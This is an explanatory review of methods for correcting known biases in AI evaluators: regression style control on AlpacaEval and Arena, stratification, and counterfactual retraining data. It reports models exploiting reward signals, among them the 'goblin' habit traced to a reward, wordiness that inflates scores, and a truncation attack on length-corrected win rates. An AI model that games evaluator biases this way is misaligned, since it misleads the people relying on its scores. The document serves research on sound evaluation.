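# Statistical adjustment versus data intervention for correcting known biases in AI evaluators

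## What AI evaluators get wrong and the two ways to correct them

An AI evaluator is any system that scores or ranks the outputs of AI models. Developers depend on evaluators because people cannot grade millions of chatbot answers, and tasks like explaining a concept or drafting a letter have no answer key. There are three main kinds. A reward model is a language model trained on preference data to give each response a numerical score. An automated grader is usually an "LLM judge", a general-purpose large language model prompted to grade a response or choose the better of two. A leaderboard collects many comparisons, from human voters or an LLM judge, and turns them into a ranking of models.

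All three tend to score answers too highly for features such as length, formatting and flattery. Length is the best studied. When evaluators favor it, wordy models rank higher on leaderboards, and models trained on a reward model's scores become wordier.

Methods for correcting an evaluator's bias fall into two groups. Statistical adjustment corrects scores or rankings after the evaluator has produced them, without changing the evaluator. Data intervention changes the training data and retrains the evaluator so that it stops relying on the feature that biases it.

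### From comparisons to scores

Most evaluators rest on pairwise comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The usual way to turn those choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons can only reveal differences between scores, because adding ten to every score leaves every predicted probability the same.

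Leaderboards apply the formula to whole models and stretch the scale. *RSI Arena* (2026) follows the rating method of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a large public voting site. On RSI Arena's scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of votes between them, provided their answers do not differ in style.

Other leaderboards report a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against a fixed opponent. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark that gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a baseline model. For each instruction, an LLM judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

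To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of responses until the preferred response tends to get the higher number. In a separate stage, another language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps this second model close to where it started, because otherwise it may drift toward whatever the reward model overvalues. Best-of-N selection, which takes less compute, uses the same scores to pick the best of N sampled responses to a prompt.

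Small errors in a reward can grow in this process. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal that was meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT but also favoured answers containing the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it scored these answers higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The models learned to use the words more often, even in conversations where nobody had selected the Nerdy personality.

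### When a preference is a bias

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, write the score of a response as a sum of two parts:

score = true quality + b(feature)

The feature is anything measurable about the response, such as its number of characters, and b is the bonus or penalty the evaluator gives for it. A known bias is a named, measured feature for which b varies with the feature's value. We cannot tell how to divide the sum from the scores alone, so every correction needs outside information: an assumption, a set of human labels, or specially constructed pairs of answers.

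In an invented example, someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A says only "ten minutes". Answer B gives the same time inside a paragraph that praises the question and describes how versatile eggs are. A's true quality is 2.0 and B's is 1.6, because the reader has to search B for the time. The evaluator adds a length bonus of 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B, so their scores become 2.1 and 2.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B then has a 60% chance of winning, when it should have 40% based on quality alone.

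If an equally long passage on egg sizes and cooking at altitude replaces the padding in B, B's quality rises to 2.8 and its score to 3.7, with the length bonus still at 0.9. The evaluator overstates B's chances (83%, against 69% on quality alone), but B is the better answer, so a sound correction leaves it ahead. Removing B's whole lead because B is longer would be an overcorrection. Someone who looked only at lengths and scores would see the longer answer score higher in both versions.

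Comparing the average scores of long and short answers therefore proves little about bias. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews clean. A simple comparison of averages then suggested that the reward model penalised opening vowels, and the apparent penalty grew as they added more typos. They also had a language model rewrite each review to change only the feature in question, then rewrite the result to change it back. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so that any incidental tidying affected both. Measured this way, the effect of an opening vowel stayed near zero.

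They then ran both tests on several leading reward models. The comparison of averages gave much larger length effects than the rewriting method, and they concluded that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of the cruder test. That conclusion probably goes too far for reward models in general. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and overconfidence. But the gap between the two tests is a good reason to distrust any figure for length bias that comes from raw averages.

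### Three things length can be

Length can make an answer better. A three-line reply to a request for a detailed briefing is worse because it is short. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) includes this among the limits of its own correction, since users sometimes explicitly ask for longer responses. The best length also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that summaries should be more concise than creative writing. A single length penalty for both tasks would be wrong for at least one of them.

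Length can also be a by-product of a better answer, since supporting evidence or a worked step adds words. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which is the amount of information in the response and depends on length. In the paper's controlled experiments, length influenced LLM judges through information mass.

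Evaluators can also reward length itself, even when the extra words add nothing. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and found that evaluators chose padded answers about 60% of the time.

Only the bare cue belongs in the bias term. In any real collection of answers, all three occur together, and telling them apart requires an independent standard of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the majority view of human readers on the same pairs. By that standard, a strong preference is not necessarily a bias. The reward models they tested favoured answers formatted as lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

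A leaderboard of human votes cannot use that standard, because the votes themselves are suspected of bias. Analysts compare it with outside benchmarks instead. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) used 127,092 head-to-head votes from Compar:IA, a French voting arena, to rank 116 models, and compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven. The benchmarks presumably overlap in what they measure, so this is weaker evidence than seven independent tests would be, and capability is only part of what readers value. Still, one would expect this result if better models also format their answers more, because removing the credit for formatting would then remove some of the credit for being better.

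### Confounders and mediators

Two terms from causal inference help to say what a correction is removing.

A confounder is a common cause of the feature and the score, so the two correlate even if neither affects the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a voting site whose users include doctors. Doctors ask niche medical questions, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other people do. In the pooled votes, jargon seems to make answers win, and a reward model trained on those votes may learn to favor jargon for everyone. The remedy is to compare votes within each group, which only works if the data identify the doctors and each group saw both plain and technical answers.

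A mediator is a link in a chain. One model writes longer answers than another, and the longer answers get higher scores, so part of the model's effect on its score passes through length. Dubois and colleagues treat length this way when they ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They separate a direct effect, which they take to reflect the quality of the response, from an indirect effect that passes through length. (They also call length a confounder in places. The usage is loose.)

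Adjusting for a confounder removes a misleading correlation, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of a real effect, which is an improvement only if that part was unwanted. If an evaluator favors longer answers simply because they are longer, adjusting for length is the right correction. But when answers are longer because they contain more useful content, the same adjustment removes credit for that content. The regression output doesn't show which of these is happening.

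### Where each correction acts

Producing and using a reward-model score takes four steps. People compare answers; developers train an evaluator on the comparisons; the evaluator scores new answers; and someone uses the scores to rank models, select responses or train another model.

Statistical adjustment corrects an evaluator's scores before they are used. An analyst can estimate how the score varies with the feature behind the bias and remove that part, reweight the comparisons, or estimate the evaluator's errors from a calibration set (outputs that have both evaluator scores and trusted human labels). Huang and colleagues call their version "post-hoc" because it needs a batch of already scored answers and changes neither the preference data nor the training. The evaluator still produces the same raw scores, so analysts have to apply the correction wherever they use them.

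Data intervention changes the evaluator's training data. It typically uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that ideally differ in only one feature. For example, a language model pads an answer without improving it, developers label the padded version as worse, and they retrain the evaluator on many such pairs. The correction becomes part of the evaluator, so nobody has to reapply it to new answers, although it may not work on them.

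The developer of a reward model can use both statistical adjustment and data intervention, but others have fewer options. A leaderboard that runs on human votes has to use adjustment, because its evaluators are visitors it can't retrain. Arena's leaderboard has shown style-adjusted ratings by default since May 2025. Someone who rents an LLM judge from another company usually can't retrain it from scratch either.

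### The bias has to be known

Both approaches require someone to identify the biasing feature first. A regression on length doesn't correct a bias toward flattery, and neither does a set of padded answers. How much bias remains uncorrected depends on how many biases nobody has identified. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by automating the search for biases.

The BiasScope system starts with a library of seven biases, including length, position and deference to authority. A "teacher" language model takes pairs of answers and rewrites the worse answer in each to display one of these biases. The rewritten answer is meant to stay wrong. The judge under study then picks a winner and explains its choice. When it picks the wrong answer, the system prompts it to elaborate on its faulty reasoning, and the teacher identifies any new bias in the elaboration. After merging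 duplicates, the system tests each candidate bias on JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If rewriting the wrong answers to show the candidate bias raises the judge's error rate, the system adds it to the library. The cycle repeats up to four times.

The search validated between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open judges. These include a "novelty bias" toward unusual information and an "exact match bias" toward answers that repeat the source's wording. The rewritten answers raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

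Those counts are somewhat inflated, because any increase in errors, however small, counts as validation. For the judge Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" was validated after raising the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three answers out of 620. The same judge's error rate on the untouched pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from one round to the next. The 14 biases validated for that judge also include length, which was in the starting library. The number found also depends on the teacher model. For one Llama judge, three different teachers led to 29, 19 and 9 validated biases.

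Length also accounts for a good deal of the effect. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the rewritten answers raised the Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%, so length could explain all but three points of the increase. But truncation may also have removed some of the other planted features, so this doesn't prove that length caused nearly all of the increase.

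JudgeBench-Pro, a harder test set built with ten of the discovered biases, provides better evidence that something besides length is involved. Its wrong answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals, yet the average error rate of five larger models was 25.9 points higher than on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 74.7%. Part of the increase comes from selection, since the set kept only pairs that another model had already misjudged in both answer orders.

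So the long lists of new biases are partly noise and partly length effects under other names, but the limitation they point to is real. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favoured the styles of particular models and particular answer orders, in addition to the biases that earlier work had tried to fix. Automated searches for biases are also becoming more useful. *UNMASK* (2026) recovered length and formatting effects from preference data without being told to look for them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six candidate biases in one reward model from 50 scored pairs, then used those biases to build retraining data.

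Regression can correct a named bias only if every answer has a value for the relevant feature. Length can be measured directly, but a feature such as "moral licensing" needs a rating from another language model, which has errors of its own. Data intervention can start from a verbal description, which is enough to instruct a rewriter. Lai and colleagues did this with the biases they had found, retraining two judges on preference data whose rejected answers displayed them. Error rates on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for one judge and from 21.5% to 20.3% for the other, while training on the unaltered data made both judges worse. The gain is modest, and checking that a rewrite changed the intended feature and little else still requires some form of measurement.

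No one had expected ChatGPT to overuse the word "goblin". OpenAI began looking into verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and it included "goblin" in the check because a safety researcher had happened to come across a few. ChatGPT's use of the word had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, which did not seem alarming at the time. Only months later, after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, did staff compare training outputs with and without the creature words and trace the habit to the reward signal. They removed that signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

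## Regression adjustment on leaderboards

Leaderboards already use a statistical model to turn comparisons into ratings. To correct a known bias, an operator can add the biasing feature to that model, estimate its effect on the outcome, and publish ratings with that effect removed. AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, began doing this for length in 2024. Arena started adjusting for length and formatting a few months later, and several other leaderboards now use a version of the same regression.

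### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did nothing about length, because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once the benchmark became a leaderboard, developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois and colleagues responded with a logistic regression that predicts, for each instruction, the probability that the LLM judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's:

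P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + L + I))

M is the model term, a constant that measures how strong the tested model is relative to the baseline. I is the instruction term. The baseline is weaker on some instructions than on others, so each instruction gets a difficulty value and each model gets its own sensitivity to difficulty. This term doesn't remove a bias. It absorbs variation that would otherwise make the other estimates noisier. L is the length term:

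L = φ × tanh(d / s)

Here d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is the coefficient the regression estimates. The tanh function is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 for much longer answers and −1 for much shorter ones, so a tenth extra paragraph counts for much less than the first.

Suppose M is −0.2, φ is 0.6, the instruction term is zero, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, L is 0.46 and the sum is 0.26, which gives a win probability of 56%. The correction sets L to zero, which leaves −0.2 and lowers the probability to 45%. The tested model was ahead only because its answer was longer. At three standard deviations, the uncorrected probability would rise only to 60%, and the corrected one would still be 45%.

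The published score is the average of these corrected probabilities over all 805 instructions. L is zero when the two answers are equally long and changes sign when they are swapped, so a model still scores 50% against itself and two models' win rates against each other still add up to 100%. Most cruder fixes, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

In causal inference terms, the corrected score estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing a cause while holding a mediator at a chosen value. Here the change is from the baseline's answers to the tested model's, and the mediator is length, held at the length of the baseline's answer. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 2,049 characters per answer, while Claude 3 Opus averaged 1,388, so the correction compares them at a length well above what Claude 3 Opus normally writes.

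Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate the difficulty of every instruction using all the models on the leaderboard, of which there are more than 120. Then they estimate each model's M, φ and sensitivity to difficulty from that model's own comparisons. Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one never changes the other models' scores, but each model also gets its own length coefficient, which is a weakness.

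### How well it worked

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily wordiness could change the score by running the same models with the standard prompt, a prompt asking for concise answers, and a prompt asking for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise prompt: raw → corrected win rate | Standard prompt: raw → corrected | Verbose prompt: raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
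| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

The baseline model's range shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across the models tested, the spread relative to the average score fell from about 25% to 10%.

The table also provides a rough check on the regression's central claim. If the prompts changed only length and the correction were right, all three corrected figures for a model would agree. Mixtral's nearly do. Claude 2.1's corrected win rate is still 12 points higher with the verbose prompt than with the concise one, compared with 15 points before the correction. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, since a model told to be brief leaves things out, but we can't determine how much from the win rates alone.

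The other main result is that AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena, which is based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is not decisive, because the bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07 and the starting correlation left little room to improve. Arena also had no style control yet, so AlpacaEval moved closer to votes that still favoured long answers. The most likely explanation is that the LLM judge favoured length more than voters did. If so, the result supports removing the judge's excess preference for length, which may be less than the whole length effect.

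The correction raised GPT-4 (0613), whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. The models that fell most were open models trained on preference data. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the suspicion that the models' developers had, deliberately or not, been optimizing for AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers.

### The truncation attack

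A length correction can give a model too much credit for short answers. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack that cuts answers to a few characters unless they are much better than the baseline's and about as long. When they applied it to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-corrected win rate was 25.9%.

A hypothetical case with 100 instructions shows why. The attacker leaves five good answers unchanged and reduces the other 95 to fragments. Four of the five win and all the fragments lose, so the raw win rate is 4%. Because full-length answers usually win and short ones always lose, the regression fits best with a very large φ, which attributes the losses to length. Setting the length term to zero then estimates how the model would do if all 100 answers were full-length. The only evidence for that estimate is the five unchanged answers, which won 80% of the time. But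 the attacker picked those five because they were good, so their win rate is not evidence of how the other 95 would have done at full length.

The defence is regularization, a penalty on large values of φ. With the penalty in place, the fit assigns poor results to the model term first and gives length only what is left over. This cut the attacked score from 25.9% to 12.2%, with almost no effect on ordinary models. The defence is partial, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw figure. (A length-balanced win rate, which averages the results for longer and shorter answers separately, did much worse, gaining 40.8 points under attack.)

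GPT-4's untouched answers got corrected scores between 30% and 38%, depending on the version, so this attack would not have helped anyone. Still, a mostly useless set of answers can get a respectable corrected score. This is possible because each model is fitted separately, so a developer who submits a model supplies every tested answer that determines its φ.

### Style control on human votes

Visitors to Arena write a question, read two anonymous answers and vote, so a correction there adjusts human judgments rather than an LLM judge's. *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024 by LMSYS, the research group then running the site, set out the method.

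An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit is already a logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data with one column per model, holding +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The fitted coefficients are the ratings. Style control appends four columns, for the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

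P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β(A) − β(B) + γ·z))

The β values are the models' ratings, z holds the four style differences, and γ holds their coefficients. Each difference is the gap between the two answers divided by their total, (A − B)/(A + B), then rescaled so that all four features have a comparable spread. Dividing by the total measures the gap relative to the answers' combined size. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

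Statisticians call extra columns like these covariates. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes static covariates, which stay fixed for each competitor, from dynamic ones, which change from one comparison to the next, like home advantage in sport. Length is a dynamic covariate because models write short answers to some questions and long ones to others. The regression needs this variation to separate the appeal of the length from the appeal of the model. If each model's answers were all the same length, no number of votes could separate the two.

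The length coefficient was 0.249, so a one-standard-deviation advantage in length turns an even match into a 56% chance of winning, worth about 43 points on Arena's scale. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all below 0.04. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor. However, the features overlap, so the estimated effect of lists depends heavily on whether the regression includes length. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

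With controls for both length and formatting, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone would have moved Opus only to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone would have moved it to 8th, even though the formatting coefficients in the full regression were small. A model's change in rank depends on the style of its answers as well as the size of the coefficients, and models with plainly formatted answers gain most from a control for formatting.

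Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one coefficient per feature for all models together. That should make a truncation attack much harder, since the attacker would have to shift a coefficient estimated from all the votes. But because the length coefficient is shared, a model whose long answers contain more useful information loses as much per standard deviation of length as one that pads.

In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emotional tone. They counted emojis and used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort responses into five tones from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The tone coefficients were 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones, all small next to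 the length coefficient of 0.238. The emoji coefficient was −0.004, so emojis seemed to have no effect on a model's chances of winning once the regression included length, formatting and tone.

The effect of tone looked larger in the unadjusted votes, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but those raw rates also reflect anything else that cheerful models did well. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them, in which case a harsh reply was the right answer. An adjustment that treats tone purely as style can't account for such requests.

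### Leaderboards in 2026

Style control is now routine on Arena. The full history of rankings that Arena released in 2026 has versions with and without it for text, vision, search and document tasks, but only versions without it for web development, images and video. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding features as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes style control, so outsiders can rerun the adjustment on released votes.

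According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena switched the search leaderboard back to plain Bradley-Terry ratings by default in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that the site interrupts with a comparison. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with, so Arena added an indicator for each bias to the regression. Neither bias involves style or reflects an answer's quality, so correcting for them is easier to defend than correcting for length.

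Other leaderboards have adapted the list of features to their own settings. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data-science analyses, controls for position and uses the same kind of covariate to study how features of the finished report relate to votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where users occasionally compare their current model with another model. Its regression includes an indicator for the current model, along with differences in length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The report also gives the effect of each control on four models' ranks.

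| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost first place because it wrote the longest answers. The loading-time control showed that slower answers won more often, although one would expect people to dislike waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that something unmeasured could explain the result. One obvious explanation is that models that reason for longer before answering sometimes give better answers. Loading time would then be partly a by-product of quality, and adjusting for it would understate the quality of the slower models. In Scale AI's head-to-head data, the thinking versions of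 Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult questions.

Leaderboards that copy Arena's features still have to estimate their own coefficients. LMArena (2025) found its coefficients fairly stable over time, but *RSI Arena*, which used the same four features with different voters and models, got a coefficient of 0.294 for lists, almost ten times Arena's 2024 value. Its length coefficient was 0.169 in the first round of voting and 0.394 in the second. The first-round estimate used only 795 votes, and its 95% interval ran from −0.036 to 0.370, so the data were consistent with no length effect. The adjustment nevertheless changed the headline result. NVIDIA's own model led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161 before adjustment, but the two were level afterwards, at 1,095 and 1,094.

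The choice of features can matter just as much. *What Wins a Vote?* reports that adjusting the French Compar:IA ranking for formatting alone left a correlation of 0.967 with the unadjusted ratings. Adding length, readability, vocabulary variety and sentence structure lowered the correlation to 0.931 and moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. Yet the larger regression correctly classified only 64.2% of the votes, against 63.5% for the formatting-only version. Two regressions can therefore fit the votes about equally well but rank a particular model very differently, which leaves little basis in the votes for choosing between them. Vocabulary variety was among the strongest features in the larger regression, and the analyst has to decide beforehand whether to treat it as style or as good writing.

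### Correcting several judge biases at once

An LLM judge can have several biases, and correcting them one by one may go wrong if they overlap. For instance, a judge might seem to favour long answers partly because it favours models from its own family and those models are wordy. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimates position bias, length bias, self-preference and severity together. It treats a model's ability as a latent variable, a quantity that analysts cannot observe directly and must infer from its effects on votes and scores.

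Their formula for pairwise comparisons extends Bradley-Terry again:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B) + γ + λ(A,r) − λ(B,r)))

The θ values are the models' abilities, γ is the advantage of appearing first, and λ is judge r's affinity for each model. Katoch and colleagues also add a length covariate and let the position effect differ between judges.

Severity matters when judges give marks, say from 1 to 10, because a model marked by a lenient judge would otherwise outrank an equally good one marked by a strict judge. The method adjusts for this with the many-facet Rasch model from educational testing, where different examiners mark different students. A high mark becomes more likely with the model's ability and less likely with the difficulty of the question and the severity of the judge. The gaps between marks needn't be equal, so moving from 8 to 9 can be harder than moving from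 5 to 6. The method then finds the single set of abilities that best fits both the comparisons and the marks, weighting the two equally.

Katoch and colleagues tested regression adjustment on MT-Bench, an older benchmark of multi-turn conversations judged by GPT-4. The length coefficient was 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268, which clearly indicates a length bias. The evidence for the other biases is weaker. The position estimate of −0.165 would mean that the judge favoured the second answer, but its interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, although Katoch and colleagues treat the bias as confirmed. The self-preference estimate of 0.411 is large and would turn an even match into a 60% chance of winning for a model from the judge's own family, but it has no interval.

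Self-preference is also hard to identify in these data. If GPT-4 is the only judge, a bonus for OpenAI's models would produce the same wins as a real superiority of those models. Only judges from other model families, or an assumption built into the fit, can separate the two. The corrected ratings are also puzzling because models affiliated with the judge's provider received the largest upward corrections, although removing a bonus should lower their ratings. Other terms in the statistical model may outweigh the bonus, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

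The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered about one pair of models in ten differently. No outside standard shows which order is right, so Katoch and colleagues ran a simulation with 30 models of known ability and six ways of scheduling the comparisons. Their method usually needed fewer comparisons than plain win rates or averaged marks to recover the true ranking, with the largest gains when the schedule was unbalanced. This is what one would expect, because adding comparisons to an unbalanced schedule doesn't remove position bias. On MT-Bench, for example, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first and llama-13b the reverse, so any position bias would have helped one and hurt the other. But the simulation only shows that the method works when biases take the form built into it, and real judges may have other biases.

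### What the regression has to assume

The regression must use roughly the right curve to link length to votes. AlpacaEval uses a curve that flattens out, Arena uses proportional differences, and Scale AI uses the plain difference in token counts. These choices imply different deductions for a very long response, so at most one can be exactly right. Arena's regression also assumes that the features' effects add up. Compar:IA's analysts tested this assumption for formatting by including all ten pairwise interactions among their five formatting features, and none had a reliable effect. This supports the assumption for features such as headers and bold text in French chats, but the reversal on Arena's search leaderboard is a reason not to assume that one set of effects holds for every kind of task.

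Regression adjustment also requires overlap, meaning that the models under comparison must sometimes produce answers of similar length. Otherwise the corrected score extrapolates beyond the data. The truncation attack creates this problem on purpose, but it can also happen without an attacker. Falcon-7B's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 478 characters against the baseline's 2,049, so its corrected win rate of 4.0% is an estimate for answers of a length it rarely wrote. Published ratings don't show how much of the score is extrapolation.

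The hardest assumption to defend is that unmeasured quality does not vary with length within a single model's answers. Giving every model its own rating accounts for stable differences between models, such as a strong model that always writes at length. It does not account for a model that writes more on questions it answers better, or whose longer answers contain a worked solution. LMSYS gives the second case as an example of what style control might miss, since step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. The length coefficient then includes some real quality, and the correction subtracts too much from the rating of every model that writes long answers.

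Suppose, for illustration, that 0.10 of Arena's length coefficient of 0.249 reflects a preference for length itself and the rest reflects better content. The adjustment then takes 43 points from a model whose answers run one standard deviation longer than its rivals', although the model earned about 26 of those points through better content. The regression can also underestimate the preference for length if models ramble when they don't know the answer, because their longer answers are then worse on average.

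*RSI Arena* reports that after an agent retrained its model using voters' feedback, the model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's model to 35 behind. A correct adjustment would have cancelled any gain from length alone, so the new answers may really have been that much better, since 61 tokens is about three sentences and leaves a lot out. Or the adjustment may have been too small for such a large change in length. A randomised experiment that varied length while holding content fixed would help settle such questions, and LMSYS said in August 2024 that it hoped to run some. Chen and colleagues' extension eight months later was still observational.

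### What if users want the longer answer?

One objection to style control is that it overrules the voters. Many people like detailed answers with clear headings, and a leaderboard of human votes is supposed to measure what people like. The objection is weaker against AlpacaEval, where the correction applies to an LLM judge that stands in for people and can be wrong about what they prefer. On Arena the voters are the standard, so an operator who discounts their taste for bold text needs some reason other than error.

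The usual reply is that the two ratings measure different things. The raw rating estimates which model people prefer as it comes, and the adjusted rating estimates which they would prefer if both answers had the same length and formatting. Someone choosing a chatbot to use with default settings should mostly care about the raw rating. The adjusted rating is more useful to a developer who will set the length and format through instructions, or to anyone who wants to know whether a new model has improved in ways that changing the formatting couldn't reproduce.

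The reply is sound, but the adjusted rating still doesn't measure substance, because the regression also removes any real benefit of length and formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side so readers can see which models' positions depend on the adjustment.

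## Stratification, matching and reweighting

A regression must assume a particular curve linking length to votes. An analyst can avoid that assumption by sorting comparisons into groups of similar cases and then choosing how much weight to give each group.

### Stratifying by length

The simplest example is the length-balanced win rate. The analyst splits the comparisons by whether the model's answer is longer or shorter than the baseline's, computes a win rate for each group (a "stratum"), and averages the two. Suppose a wordy model writes the longer answer on 600 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and wins 60% of those, but wins only 40% of the other 205. Its raw win rate is 55%, but its length-balanced win rate is 50%, because the two groups count equally however often the model writes the longer answer.

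Writing a much longer answer may still help after balancing, since answers 50 and 3,000 characters longer than the baseline's fall in the same stratum. That may be why balancing corrected less than regression in a comparison by Dubois and colleagues. Balancing raised the correlation with Arena only from 0.94 to 0.95, while regression raised it to 0.98. The relative spread of scores across concise, standard and verbose prompts was 15% with balancing and 10% with regression.

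The truncation attack produced a much bigger difference, adding 40.8 points to the length-balanced win rate and 8.5 to the regression-adjusted one. Suppose the attacker keeps 34 good answers, all slightly longer than the baseline's, and cuts the other 771 to fragments. If 30 of the 34 win and every fragment loses, the raw win rate is 3.7%. The length-balanced win rate is 44%, the average of 88% for the intact answers and 0% for the fragments. Weighting the two strata equally makes each intact answer count about 23 times as much as each fragment.

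A nearly empty stratum also causes trouble without an attacker. If an honest but wordy model writes a shorter answer only ten times, those ten results determine half its score. The standard error of the balanced win rate is then about 8 points, compared with less than 2 for the raw one. Finer strata would control length better but would leave more groups this small.

### Matching the reference answers

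Matching avoids empty strata by creating the necessary comparisons. In AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer every AlpacaEval instruction five times, once in each of the ranges 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference from the same range. This changes the test data but not the evaluator, so it isn't a data intervention. The judge has the same biases, but is given fewer pairs that trigger its length bias.

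The design follows from how they split the win rate into desirability and information mass. They define desirability as the probability that a judge accepts a response, and they measure information mass by conditional entropy, a statistical gauge of information content. They treat quality as proportional to the sum of the two.

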